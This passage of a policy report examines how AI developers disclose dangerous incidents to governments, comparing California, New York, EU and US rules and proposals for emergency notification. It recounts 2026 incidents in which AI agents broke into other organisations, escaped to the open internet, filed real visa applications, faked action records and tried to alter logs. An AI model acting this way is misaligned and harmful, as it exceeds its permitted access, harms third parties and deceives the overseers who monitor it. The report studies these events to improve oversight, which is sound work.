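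The example leaves out that a developer can use what it finds to fix the model, which is an important reason to look. A company that worries about its agents escaping will search its logs regardless of the reporting rule. The discouraging effect should be strongest where a finding would be damaging to reveal and hard to fix.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can be better because more firms investigate and more good news reaches buyers. That advantage matters less for halt decisions, because officials mainly need the bad news, which firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model still hide. The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that a developer that privately learns of a danger might stop its AI system without telling anyone. The strength of that argument depends on how much one trusts developers to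 act against their commercial interest when nobody is watching.

If firms must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were, then in Polinsky and Shavell's model buyers no longer care about the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Firms still want to know the risk so that they can set their prices. But this result holds only when a company can pay for the harm it causes, and the harm from a serious AI accident might exceed any developer's assets.

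### A duty to search, and leniency for those who report

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how hard firms search, it should make disclosure mandatory, because a duty to disclose could no longer discourage them from searching. For AI, that would mean requiring developers to monitor their models and review their logs to a set standard, and to report what they find.

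It is hard to specify what developers must search for. Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test their products against a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A rule written in July 2026 that required developers to search for break-ins would probably have missed Anthropic's visa applications and the false police tip. It would still have been useful, because a company that had not searched would have been liable, rather than being treated like one that had searched and found nothing.

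Leniency instead lowers the penalty for those who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell propose charging people who report themselves the expected penalty for keeping quiet. Someone who faces a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty would pay $100,000 if they confessed. The expected penalty is the same, so the deterrent is as strong as before, and the authority no longer has to spend money investigating those who confess. The same reasoning applies to accidents, where someone causes harm despite taking precautions.

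Leniency is more limited for an AI developer than in the original model, because the developer bears the losses from reporting as well as paying the reduced fine. Even if the government waives the fine entirely, as the table above already assumes, the condition for reporting is still *qF > D*. Leniency therefore has to come with a heavy separate penalty for concealment. Kaplow and Shavell describe existing US laws with such penalties: a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances faces penalties apart from any for the release itself, and a driver who leaves the scene of an accident without reporting it commits a crime.

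Leniency can also make companies somewhat less reluctant to look for danger, since a company that expects mild treatment has less to fear from what it finds. But it gives a company little reason to start looking if there is no penalty for not looking, so leniency and such a penalty work better together.

### Developers who expect no harm

A developer may also say nothing because it honestly believes there is no danger, rather than out of calculation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this possibility. In the model, developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society about the harm their systems will do, and the regulator cannot observe what any developer expects.

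The regulator could charge the developer for whatever harm its system turns out to cause. This works perfectly if both have the same expectations about harm. But an optimistic developer expects to owe little and releases the system too widely, and one that thinks harm is impossible ignores the charge. The regulator could instead charge in advance and add a surcharge for optimism, but developers would then pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to reduce what they owe.

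Guerreiro and colleagues show that a different policy achieves the best outcome in their model, even if the regulator does not know what developers believe. When uncertainty is high, the regulator allows release only to a limited number of users. It then uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

Optimism weakens the reporting condition just as it weakens the charge. The developer acts on its own estimates of *q* and *F*, and if it sees no danger, it won't think it has anything to conceal. This may describe OpenAI's on-call staff in June better than any calculation about fines does. They knew that agents were using a message board and advised that the test could continue.

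Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish honest disagreement from hidden evidence. They expect liability for actual harm to work well where developers know much more than regulators but the two sides disagree little about the risks. An emergency halt can involve both disagreement and hidden evidence. Their policy also relies on a test whose results everyone can see. In the incidents of 2026, much of the damage happened during tests, and some of the results sat unread in the company's files. Required testing would help with a halt only if the test were contained and the regulator could see the records.

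### Why developers spoke in 2026

The disclosures of 2026 may be evidence that developers will report without compulsion, but how voluntary each one was depends on how likely the facts were to come out anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose events like its agents' use of the German wiki, although the European Union's AI Act might.

The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence that developers are willing to report danger. Hochberg (2026) notes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI and had the name of OpenAI's server in its records. Concealment had a close to 100% chance of failing, and at that level even the modest fine in the table, followed by an unavoidable halt, makes reporting the better choice for the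 developer.

OpenAI gave a fuller account later, after pressure from influential people. In July, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, asked the company to release a detailed transcript, according to Fortune. OpenAI said it intended to reveal more but gave no date. It published its technical report a month later.

With the wiki, discovery must have seemed much less likely, and OpenAI kept quiet until outsiders found the edits. When asked why it had waited for the Reuters story before discussing the matter publicly, it did not immediately answer, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The reporting condition predicts this silence for a low *q*, but the company's own explanation is also plausible. It said it had already disclosed similar behaviour, which according to SiliconANGLE it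 had done in the safety notes for GPT-5.6 and in research on the coding agents it runs internally. On that reading, nobody at OpenAI thought there was anything new to disclose, so the company never weighed up a disclosure and rejected it. Exposure did have an effect, since OpenAI then promised to have a framework for such disclosures within weeks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports.

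Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence against the pessimistic view. In the first group of incidents, its models had broken into three organisations. Two of them had noticed nothing, and the evidence was in Anthropic's own files, so the company could probably have kept at least some of the story quiet. Instead, it published within a week of finding the incidents. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and anything it found was likely to be more bad news. A firm that looks only to publish good results would not have disclosed the break-ins, though it might have welcomed the chance to report that the larger search had found nothing worse.

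OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic's first search. A rival's disclosure can also make a company more willing to report its own incident. The report does less damage to the company's name when a competitor has just admitted something similar, and the incident is more likely to be discovered anyway because victims, journalists and officials start to look. Silence also becomes more suspicious, which restores some of the pressure in Grossman's argument. A company that wants officials to believe its future reassurances has a further reason to disclose, because a record of reporting bad news makes it more credible.

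Fear of a shared disaster may also lead a developer to report danger. In Ding's model, a laboratory that would suffer from an industry-wide accident sometimes warns others even with no outside reward, and these warnings lower the overall risk despite the competitor's response.

Warnings about what a model can do are weaker evidence than admissions of what it has done, because they also advertise the product. OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview that Ding cites, described Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview in April as "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, announcing a dangerous capability may attract customers, but it is hard to see how announcing a break-in would.

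The companies also gave up fairly little by reporting these incidents, which limits how far the incidents can reassure a government. They stopped tests, training runs and research models but kept their main products on sale. None of these disclosures shows what a developer would do if an honest report was likely to take its best-selling model off the market for weeks.

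## What must developers report to governments now, and how quickly?

As of December 2026, frontier developers must report some incidents to California and the European Union, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test, before anyone gets hurt, usually has no clear duty to tell a government. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained in September that no US federal law is aimed at such behaviour either. In October the White House said that notification was "not optional", but it cited no law requiring it.

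### The laws and their deadlines

California's law, in force since January 2026, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and requires their developers to report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
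- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

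New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories. The governor signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting duty is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the penalties are in the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

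Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission accepts the code as a way of showing compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

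A fourth rule, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to any company with publicly traded shares. It covers cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, whether or not they involve AI.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | European Union (AI Act and code) | US securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious incident in which the model was directly or indirectly involved | Cybersecurity incident material to investors |
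| **What starts the clock** | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The company decides that the incident is material |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 4 business days |
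| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The public, through an SEC filing |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records law; officials may share it with other state bodies and the federal government | Exempt from public records law; officials may share it with other government bodies | The Act's confidentiality rules apply | None |
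| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | SEC enforcement action |

In both states, every frontier developer must report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for not reporting.

When the clock starts can matter as much as the deadline. Suppose engineers see strong evidence of an incident on day 1, but managers don't conclude that it meets the legal definition until day 10. In New York the report is due on day 4, because the clock starts when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In California the company could argue that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only on day 10, so the report would be due on day 25. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety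 Bill Signed Into Law*, the New York law's sponsor presents this wider trigger as one of its advantages over California's law.

The 24-hour deadline in both states applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already suffered harm. Under these laws, a developer that expects its model to cause a first death tomorrow must report today only if the model has also deceived it in the way the fourth category describes.

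The laws also differ on stolen model weights. A government would want to know about a theft at once, because the developer can no longer shut down every copy. The EU code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days, but in California and New York the theft alone is not a critical safety incident.

The EU's maximum penalty is also far larger. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. In the reporting condition from the previous section, *qF > D*, a fine based on revenue rises with the cost of a halt. Halting the whole business for a week would lose about 1.9% of annual revenue, so the expected fine at the EU maximum exceeds that loss if the chance of discovery is above 64%, whatever the company's size. This assumes that the Commission would impose the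 maximum for a single failure to report, which it might not.

### Two incidents under each rule

OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. No injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category of California's reporting rules could apply. Some agents had faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. But a report was due only if the deception also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way. If it did show that risk, and OpenAI discovered the deception along with the break-in, the deadline was 4 August.

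New York's law was not yet in force, but it would have given OpenAI until 23 July to report the incident if it had qualified. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach fell on 25 July. The SEC rule did not apply because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded.

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, before any of these dates. If Reuters' sources are right that it already knew on 16 July, the New York deadline would have been 19 July and the EU deadline 21 July. None of the rules would have brought the first news forward by more than about two days. The EU rule might have made that news more informative, because the initial report must include what the company knows about the chain of events that led to the incident. For OpenAI, that chain went back to the message board that a team had noticed in May. The public first read about those events on 26 August. California's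 reporting form requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act's reporting rule applied to these incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

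The Act's definition of a serious incident is part of the difficulty. It lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The code does, but it gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before its release. OpenAI's agents were in a test, although the break-in was on another company's live servers.

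The Commission has acted as though the Act does apply. Its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about the summer's break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office gained its enforcement powers only in August, after the Hugging Face incident.

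Anthropic's visa applications are a simpler case. Nobody was hurt, no system was breached, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic, so California's law required no report and New York's would not have either. The EU rule probably did not apply, since filling in a public form is not a cyberattack and caused no serious harm. Anthropic was not publicly traded at the time, and the incident would hardly have been material to investors anyway. Apparently, none of these rules required the report that led the White House to declare notification mandatory.

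### Alarming behaviour that has harmed nobody

No rule clearly required OpenAI to report what its team saw in late May, after agents in training had reached the open internet. The agents had injured nobody and had not yet broken into another company. They had got around a restriction, which might count as deceiving the developer, but it would have been hard to show in May that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Merken and Scarcella describe the same gap in federal law, where a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

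The EU code requires developers to report data on near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident. This data is not due in the initial report, and the final report can come up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

When it is unclear whether an incident must be reported, the company decides, and OpenAI has reported one such incident but not another. It sent the Commission a report about its agents' use of the German wiki, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required one. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be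 before a company has to report it.

There are good reasons not to require developers to report every worrying test result. A small state office could not read reports on all of the tens of thousands of episodes already under examination in September, and it could easily miss the few that mattered. The requirement could also discourage testing, as the previous section explained. Both problems are reasons for a narrower trigger, such as an agent reaching the internet when its developer believed it could not. This trigger is easy to define, and it would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May.

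New York could add such a trigger without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements. California has less flexibility under SB 53. Its Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, but these determine only which models and companies the law covers, not what counts as a critical safety incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, identifies how to sort incident information as one of the choices California must make early. It also concludes that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Other states have an interest in the outcome because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

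### Models that only the developer uses

Incident reports are of limited use to an official who doesn't know that a model exists. As described earlier, regulators may lack the power to demand facts about an internal model until they have established that the law covers it, and they may need those same facts to establish that. Each of the laws solves a different part of this problem, but none solves it completely.

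New York requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew their registration every two years. Officials will therefore know which companies to ask. But Kwon and Casper point out that registration does not reveal which internal models a company has or what those models can do. California has no register, so its officials must work out which companies the state's law covers.

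Both states also require large developers to send summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the change. Through these summaries, officials learn about internal models even when nothing has gone wrong.

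A developer can use a new model internally and put it on sale between two quarterly summaries, so officials could first read about the risks of its internal use after the model is on sale. If a six-week period of internal use, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, begins at a random point between two summaries 13 weeks apart, there is a 54% chance that it will end before the next summary is due.

The summaries also don't have to include the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper note that neither state has an independent way to check the summaries. A developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company could also change an internal model in many small steps without judging any one step large enough to need a new assessment.

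It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, and a developer that keeps its model in-house may not be doing that. But one of the Act's recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most models doing operational work inside a company, because such work usually involves connecting the model to tools and infrastructure.

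Even then, the AI Office would know much less about an internal model than about a released one. Developers must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Before that, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes. The AI Office can request more, but it has to know what to request. Its October questions concerned break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made public.

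### The White House statement of 9 October

After Anthropic reported the visa applications and other incidents, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, issued a statement saying that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" (full text in Curi et al.). Companies must also repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and put safeguards in place. The statement calls this a national security obligation and warns that the government will not tolerate delayed notification. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

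The statement cites no statute or regulation for the obligation. It refers to the president's creation of the task force and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the voluntary accord they had signed ten days earlier. Neither seems enough to create a legal duty for "all companies", particularly those that did not sign the memorandum.

Several things that a company would need to know are also missing:

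- The statement does not define an incident. Read literally, it could cover every one of the tens of thousands of episodes under examination, including failed attempts in deliberately hostile tests.
- "Immediately" has no starting point or limit. Anthropic had told the State Department 8 to 17 days after finding the visa applications, and a company reading the statement could not tell how much sooner it would have to act.
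- Companies must be open with the public and with those affected, but the statement names no office to receive reports and does not mention confidentiality. A company that published every incident at once might reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it.
- Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

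Developers still have reasons to comply. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) co-chairs the task force, and Merken and Scarcella explain that the FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known dangers. The Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer crime laws against a company that knowingly or recklessly let its AI system commit an offence. But these laws cover deception and crime, so a company that says nothing about a worrying test may not have broken any of them.

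The statement's one advantage over the state laws is its apparently broader scope. It was a response to incidents such as the visa applications, so the administration evidently expects to hear about more than deaths and billion-dollar losses. A written rule with the same scope, a named recipient and a deadline would fill much of the gap in the state laws.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

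The earlier agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and help ensure that it does not enter other systems in unintended ways.
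2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of the others.

According to Mascellino, all of this reporting ends with the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends information to the government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

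The accord could still shorten some of the delays before a halt. Better monitoring would help companies detect incidents sooner, and a board committee that receives reports directly might have heard about the May message board. An outside auditor would also make it harder for a company to keep a serious incident quiet, but if the auditor reports only to the board, the board can still decide not to disclose it.

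According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. More detailed minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could include a rule on when to notify the government, but the accord does not guarantee one.

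### Proposals in Washington

Several federal proposals would go further. Merken and Scarcella reported in September that a bill before Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It comes closest to filling the gap that the May events exposed, because companies would have to report even if nobody had been harmed. Like any rule on near misses, however, it could bring officials thousands of reports about behaviour that developers provoked on purpose in tests. The bill's usefulness would depend largely on how it distinguished those tests from a real attempt to escape.

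Senators were also considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. One version would let the secretary of commerce seek evidence of a company's precautions. Officials would then learn how hard the company looks for problems, which they can rarely learn from incident reports. But they would have to ask for this evidence, so the power would be more useful for judging a company's reassurances than for learning about an emergency.

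The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would give officials the most detailed information, because they could obtain a model's weights and test it themselves instead of relying on a summary. But the main sanction is a ban on releasing a model that does not comply, and the bill defines release as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper observe that a developer could therefore breach the duty to cooperate and use a powerful model internally for years without officials finding out. Giving the government a copy of the weights would also increase the risk of theft.

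Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework in October for companies' internal use of AI. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). An official with this information would know which internal models were being used to build their successors, and could ask about those first in an emergency. Companies are likely to object that their research methods are among their most valuable secrets. The disclosures would also describe only normal practice and would not alert anyone when something went wrong, so an incident-reporting rule would be needed as well.

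A federal law could also weaken existing duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and according to Wiley's summary, the Trump administration has been promoting a single federal law to replace differing state rules. California and New York would both let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of each report at the same time as federal authorities receive theirs.

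## What would make an emergency notification usable?

A developer can obey a reporting law and still send officials something they cannot act on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into four elements: the body that receives the report, the event that triggers it, the deadline, and the consequence of not reporting. The White House statement of 9 October settled none of them. A report's usefulness in a halt decision also depends on its contents, how securely it is sent, whether updates follow, the sender's legal risk, and whether both sides have practised.

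### Three reporting systems in daily use

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.72, requires US nuclear plants to report events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event. An operator that declares an emergency must tell state and local authorities and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), all within an hour. Operators generally have four hours to report an automatic shutdown of a running reactor. Events with an eight-hour deadline include faults that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system that day, so operators must report some near misses too. Operators phone a centre that the NRC staffs around the clock, and they must keep the line open if the NRC asks.

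The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health to report significant cyber incidents in stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the company must send an early warning that covers little more than whether it suspects an attack and whether the incident might affect other countries. It must send an assessment of severity within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that.

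The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential, voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs it, so the reports don't go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA's analysts remove the names. If someone broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

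| | US nuclear events | EU cyber incidents (NIS2) | US aviation safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **First report** | 1, 4 or 8 hours | 24 hours | 10 days, to qualify for protection |
| **Later reports** | Phone updates; for many events, a written report within 60 days | 72 hours, then one month | Analysts may phone the sender before removing the name |
| **Yearly volume** | Roughly 600, including reports under other rules from hospitals and industry | No comparable single figure; national authorities send the EU's cybersecurity agency summaries every three months | Roughly 100,000 |
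| **Main use** | Deciding on an emergency response | Containing an attack and warning others | Finding hazards before they cause an accident |

The NRC gets fewer than two notifications a day, so an officer can discuss each one with the plant. NASA gets about 270 reports a day, which works for finding patterns but would be far too many if each might require a decision within the hour. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes continuous information sharing for collective learning from formal notification of an incident to a designated authority.

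AI probably needs both mandatory and voluntary reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended combining them, and pointed out that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already accepts both through one web portal. One office could therefore run both channels, as long as emergency notifications don't wait in the same queue as other reports.

A mandatory system can take years to start. Congress passed the US counterpart to NIS2 in 2022. It sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting serious cyber incidents and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments. *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) reported in July that the rule implementing the law was nearly ready. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting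 White House review in November.

### What became of the proposals for AI

Two proposals cover most parts of a notification system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about their training runs, test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Other developers would receive the information about risks and safeguards, but only if they contributed their own. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts and proposes a central US office, the coordinator, to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond.

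Both proposals drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that the order stretched a legal power that officials had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, before that could become a problem.

The job of designing a federal channel came up again in October 2026, when the White House task force gave it to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, including "Notify Government" as the ninth.

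*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require developers to commit in advance to tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. It is a revised and retitled version of a 2025 paper on emergency response measures, but it is mostly about prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It therefore gives less help with the emergency call itself.

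### What should trigger a report

A trigger based on harm is easy to apply but comes too late for an emergency halt. It can also miss serious cases. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief recommends that reporting also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

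Unauthorised action by an agent is an earlier trigger for notification. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. This would probably cover the agents that reached the internet in May. It could also cover Anthropic's visa applications, which Hoefer says began when a practice form failed to load and the model found the real one. But the agencies left severity scores for future work, so a company must decide what counts as significant. They also exclude actions that an outside attacker tricked the agent into taking. An emergency rule should include those, because a hijacked agent can need to be stopped just as urgently.

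A capability threshold can trigger a report before the model has done anything wrong, for instance when a test shows that it can break into well-defended networks. But the capability is hard to define, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much, because they fear liability for staying silent, or too little, because they fear that a report outside the definition won't have legal protection.

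Near misses give the earliest warning but also generate the most reports. NIST, NSA and CISA count an event as a near miss if it presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. That definition could cover many blocked attempts by agents that work on thousands of tasks a day.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes defining incidents separately for each model instead of using a fixed list. Before releasing a model, a developer would set out a case for why it does not threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, one escape would be reportable even if it harmed nobody. But the developer writes the claims, and it is hard to show that an event has weakened a vague claim, so somebody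 in government would have to reject vague ones.

People also have to be able to apply the definition quickly. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, which summarises the same proposal, warns that a narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one delays the response while people argue about whether the event qualifies. A short list of events would work better for the emergency line: an agent reaches the internet when it should not, uses credentials nobody gave it, copies model weights, or disables its monitoring. Crossing a capability threshold would also belong on the list. Blocked attempts could go to the slower channel in batches.

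### The buffer between reporting and pausing

If a developer must report a capability only when it is dangerous enough to justify a pause, officials start learning about the model when they should already be deciding whether to halt it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues for setting the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for a pause. The proposal concerns a hypothetical government-run AI project whose technical teams report to its leaders, but the reasoning applies equally to a company reporting to a state.

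The size of the buffer depends on how fast the model improves and how slowly people respond:

*buffer ≥ rate of improvement × (time between tests + time to respond)*

Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises by two points a week, the developer tests it every four weeks, and officials need three weeks to assess a report and order a pause. In the worst case, the model passes the reporting threshold just after a test, and its score rises 14 points in the seven weeks before officials order a pause. If a pause is warranted at 80, the reporting threshold must therefore be 66 or lower. Weekly testing would cut the necessary gap between the two thresholds to eight points.

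This calculation fails if the model improves in jumps, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers possible. The proposal therefore combines capability triggers with reports at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and after every set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). In 2025, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase, so a sudden jump could go unnoticed for longest under Google DeepMind's policy.

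A buffer can also be so wide that almost every new model crosses the reporting threshold, and officials then learn to file the reports without reading them. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, that gives each threshold its own consequence. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra safeguards and oversight, while crossing a "red line" can stop its development or release. Attaching an action to the lower threshold gives people a reason to keep paying attention to it.

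### When the clock should start

A reporting deadline can start from an automated alert, a person's review of that alert, or the company's conclusion that it has a reportable incident. Starting from every alert would overwhelm everyone with false alarms, while starting from the company's conclusion lets a slow or mistaken company avoid the deadline. OpenAI's on-call staff never concluded in June that they had an emergency, so a deadline that depended on their conclusion would not have started.

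US nuclear rules limit the time for deciding whether there is an emergency, as well as the time for reporting it. Once instruments show that a plant has crossed an emergency threshold, the operator must be able to assess and declare the emergency within 15 minutes. The operator then has one hour from the declaration to tell the NRC. Operators can decide that quickly because they agreed on the thresholds with the regulator beforehand. AI developers have few such thresholds, so 15 minutes would be unrealistic. A rule could instead give them a few hours to classify an event, starting when a person first reviews evidence that an agent has crossed a listed boundary. If the company still could not decide by then, it would have to report the event.

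The notification deadline could be short. O'Brien and colleagues note that US federal agencies must report their own cyber incidents to CISA within one hour of discovery.

### Who should receive the report

Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the security to protect the information, the technical skill to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. A recipient without authority can only forward the report, and one without technical skill has to ask the developer what it means. When Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the department could check its own website for damage but was poorly equipped to judge whether the model should keep running.

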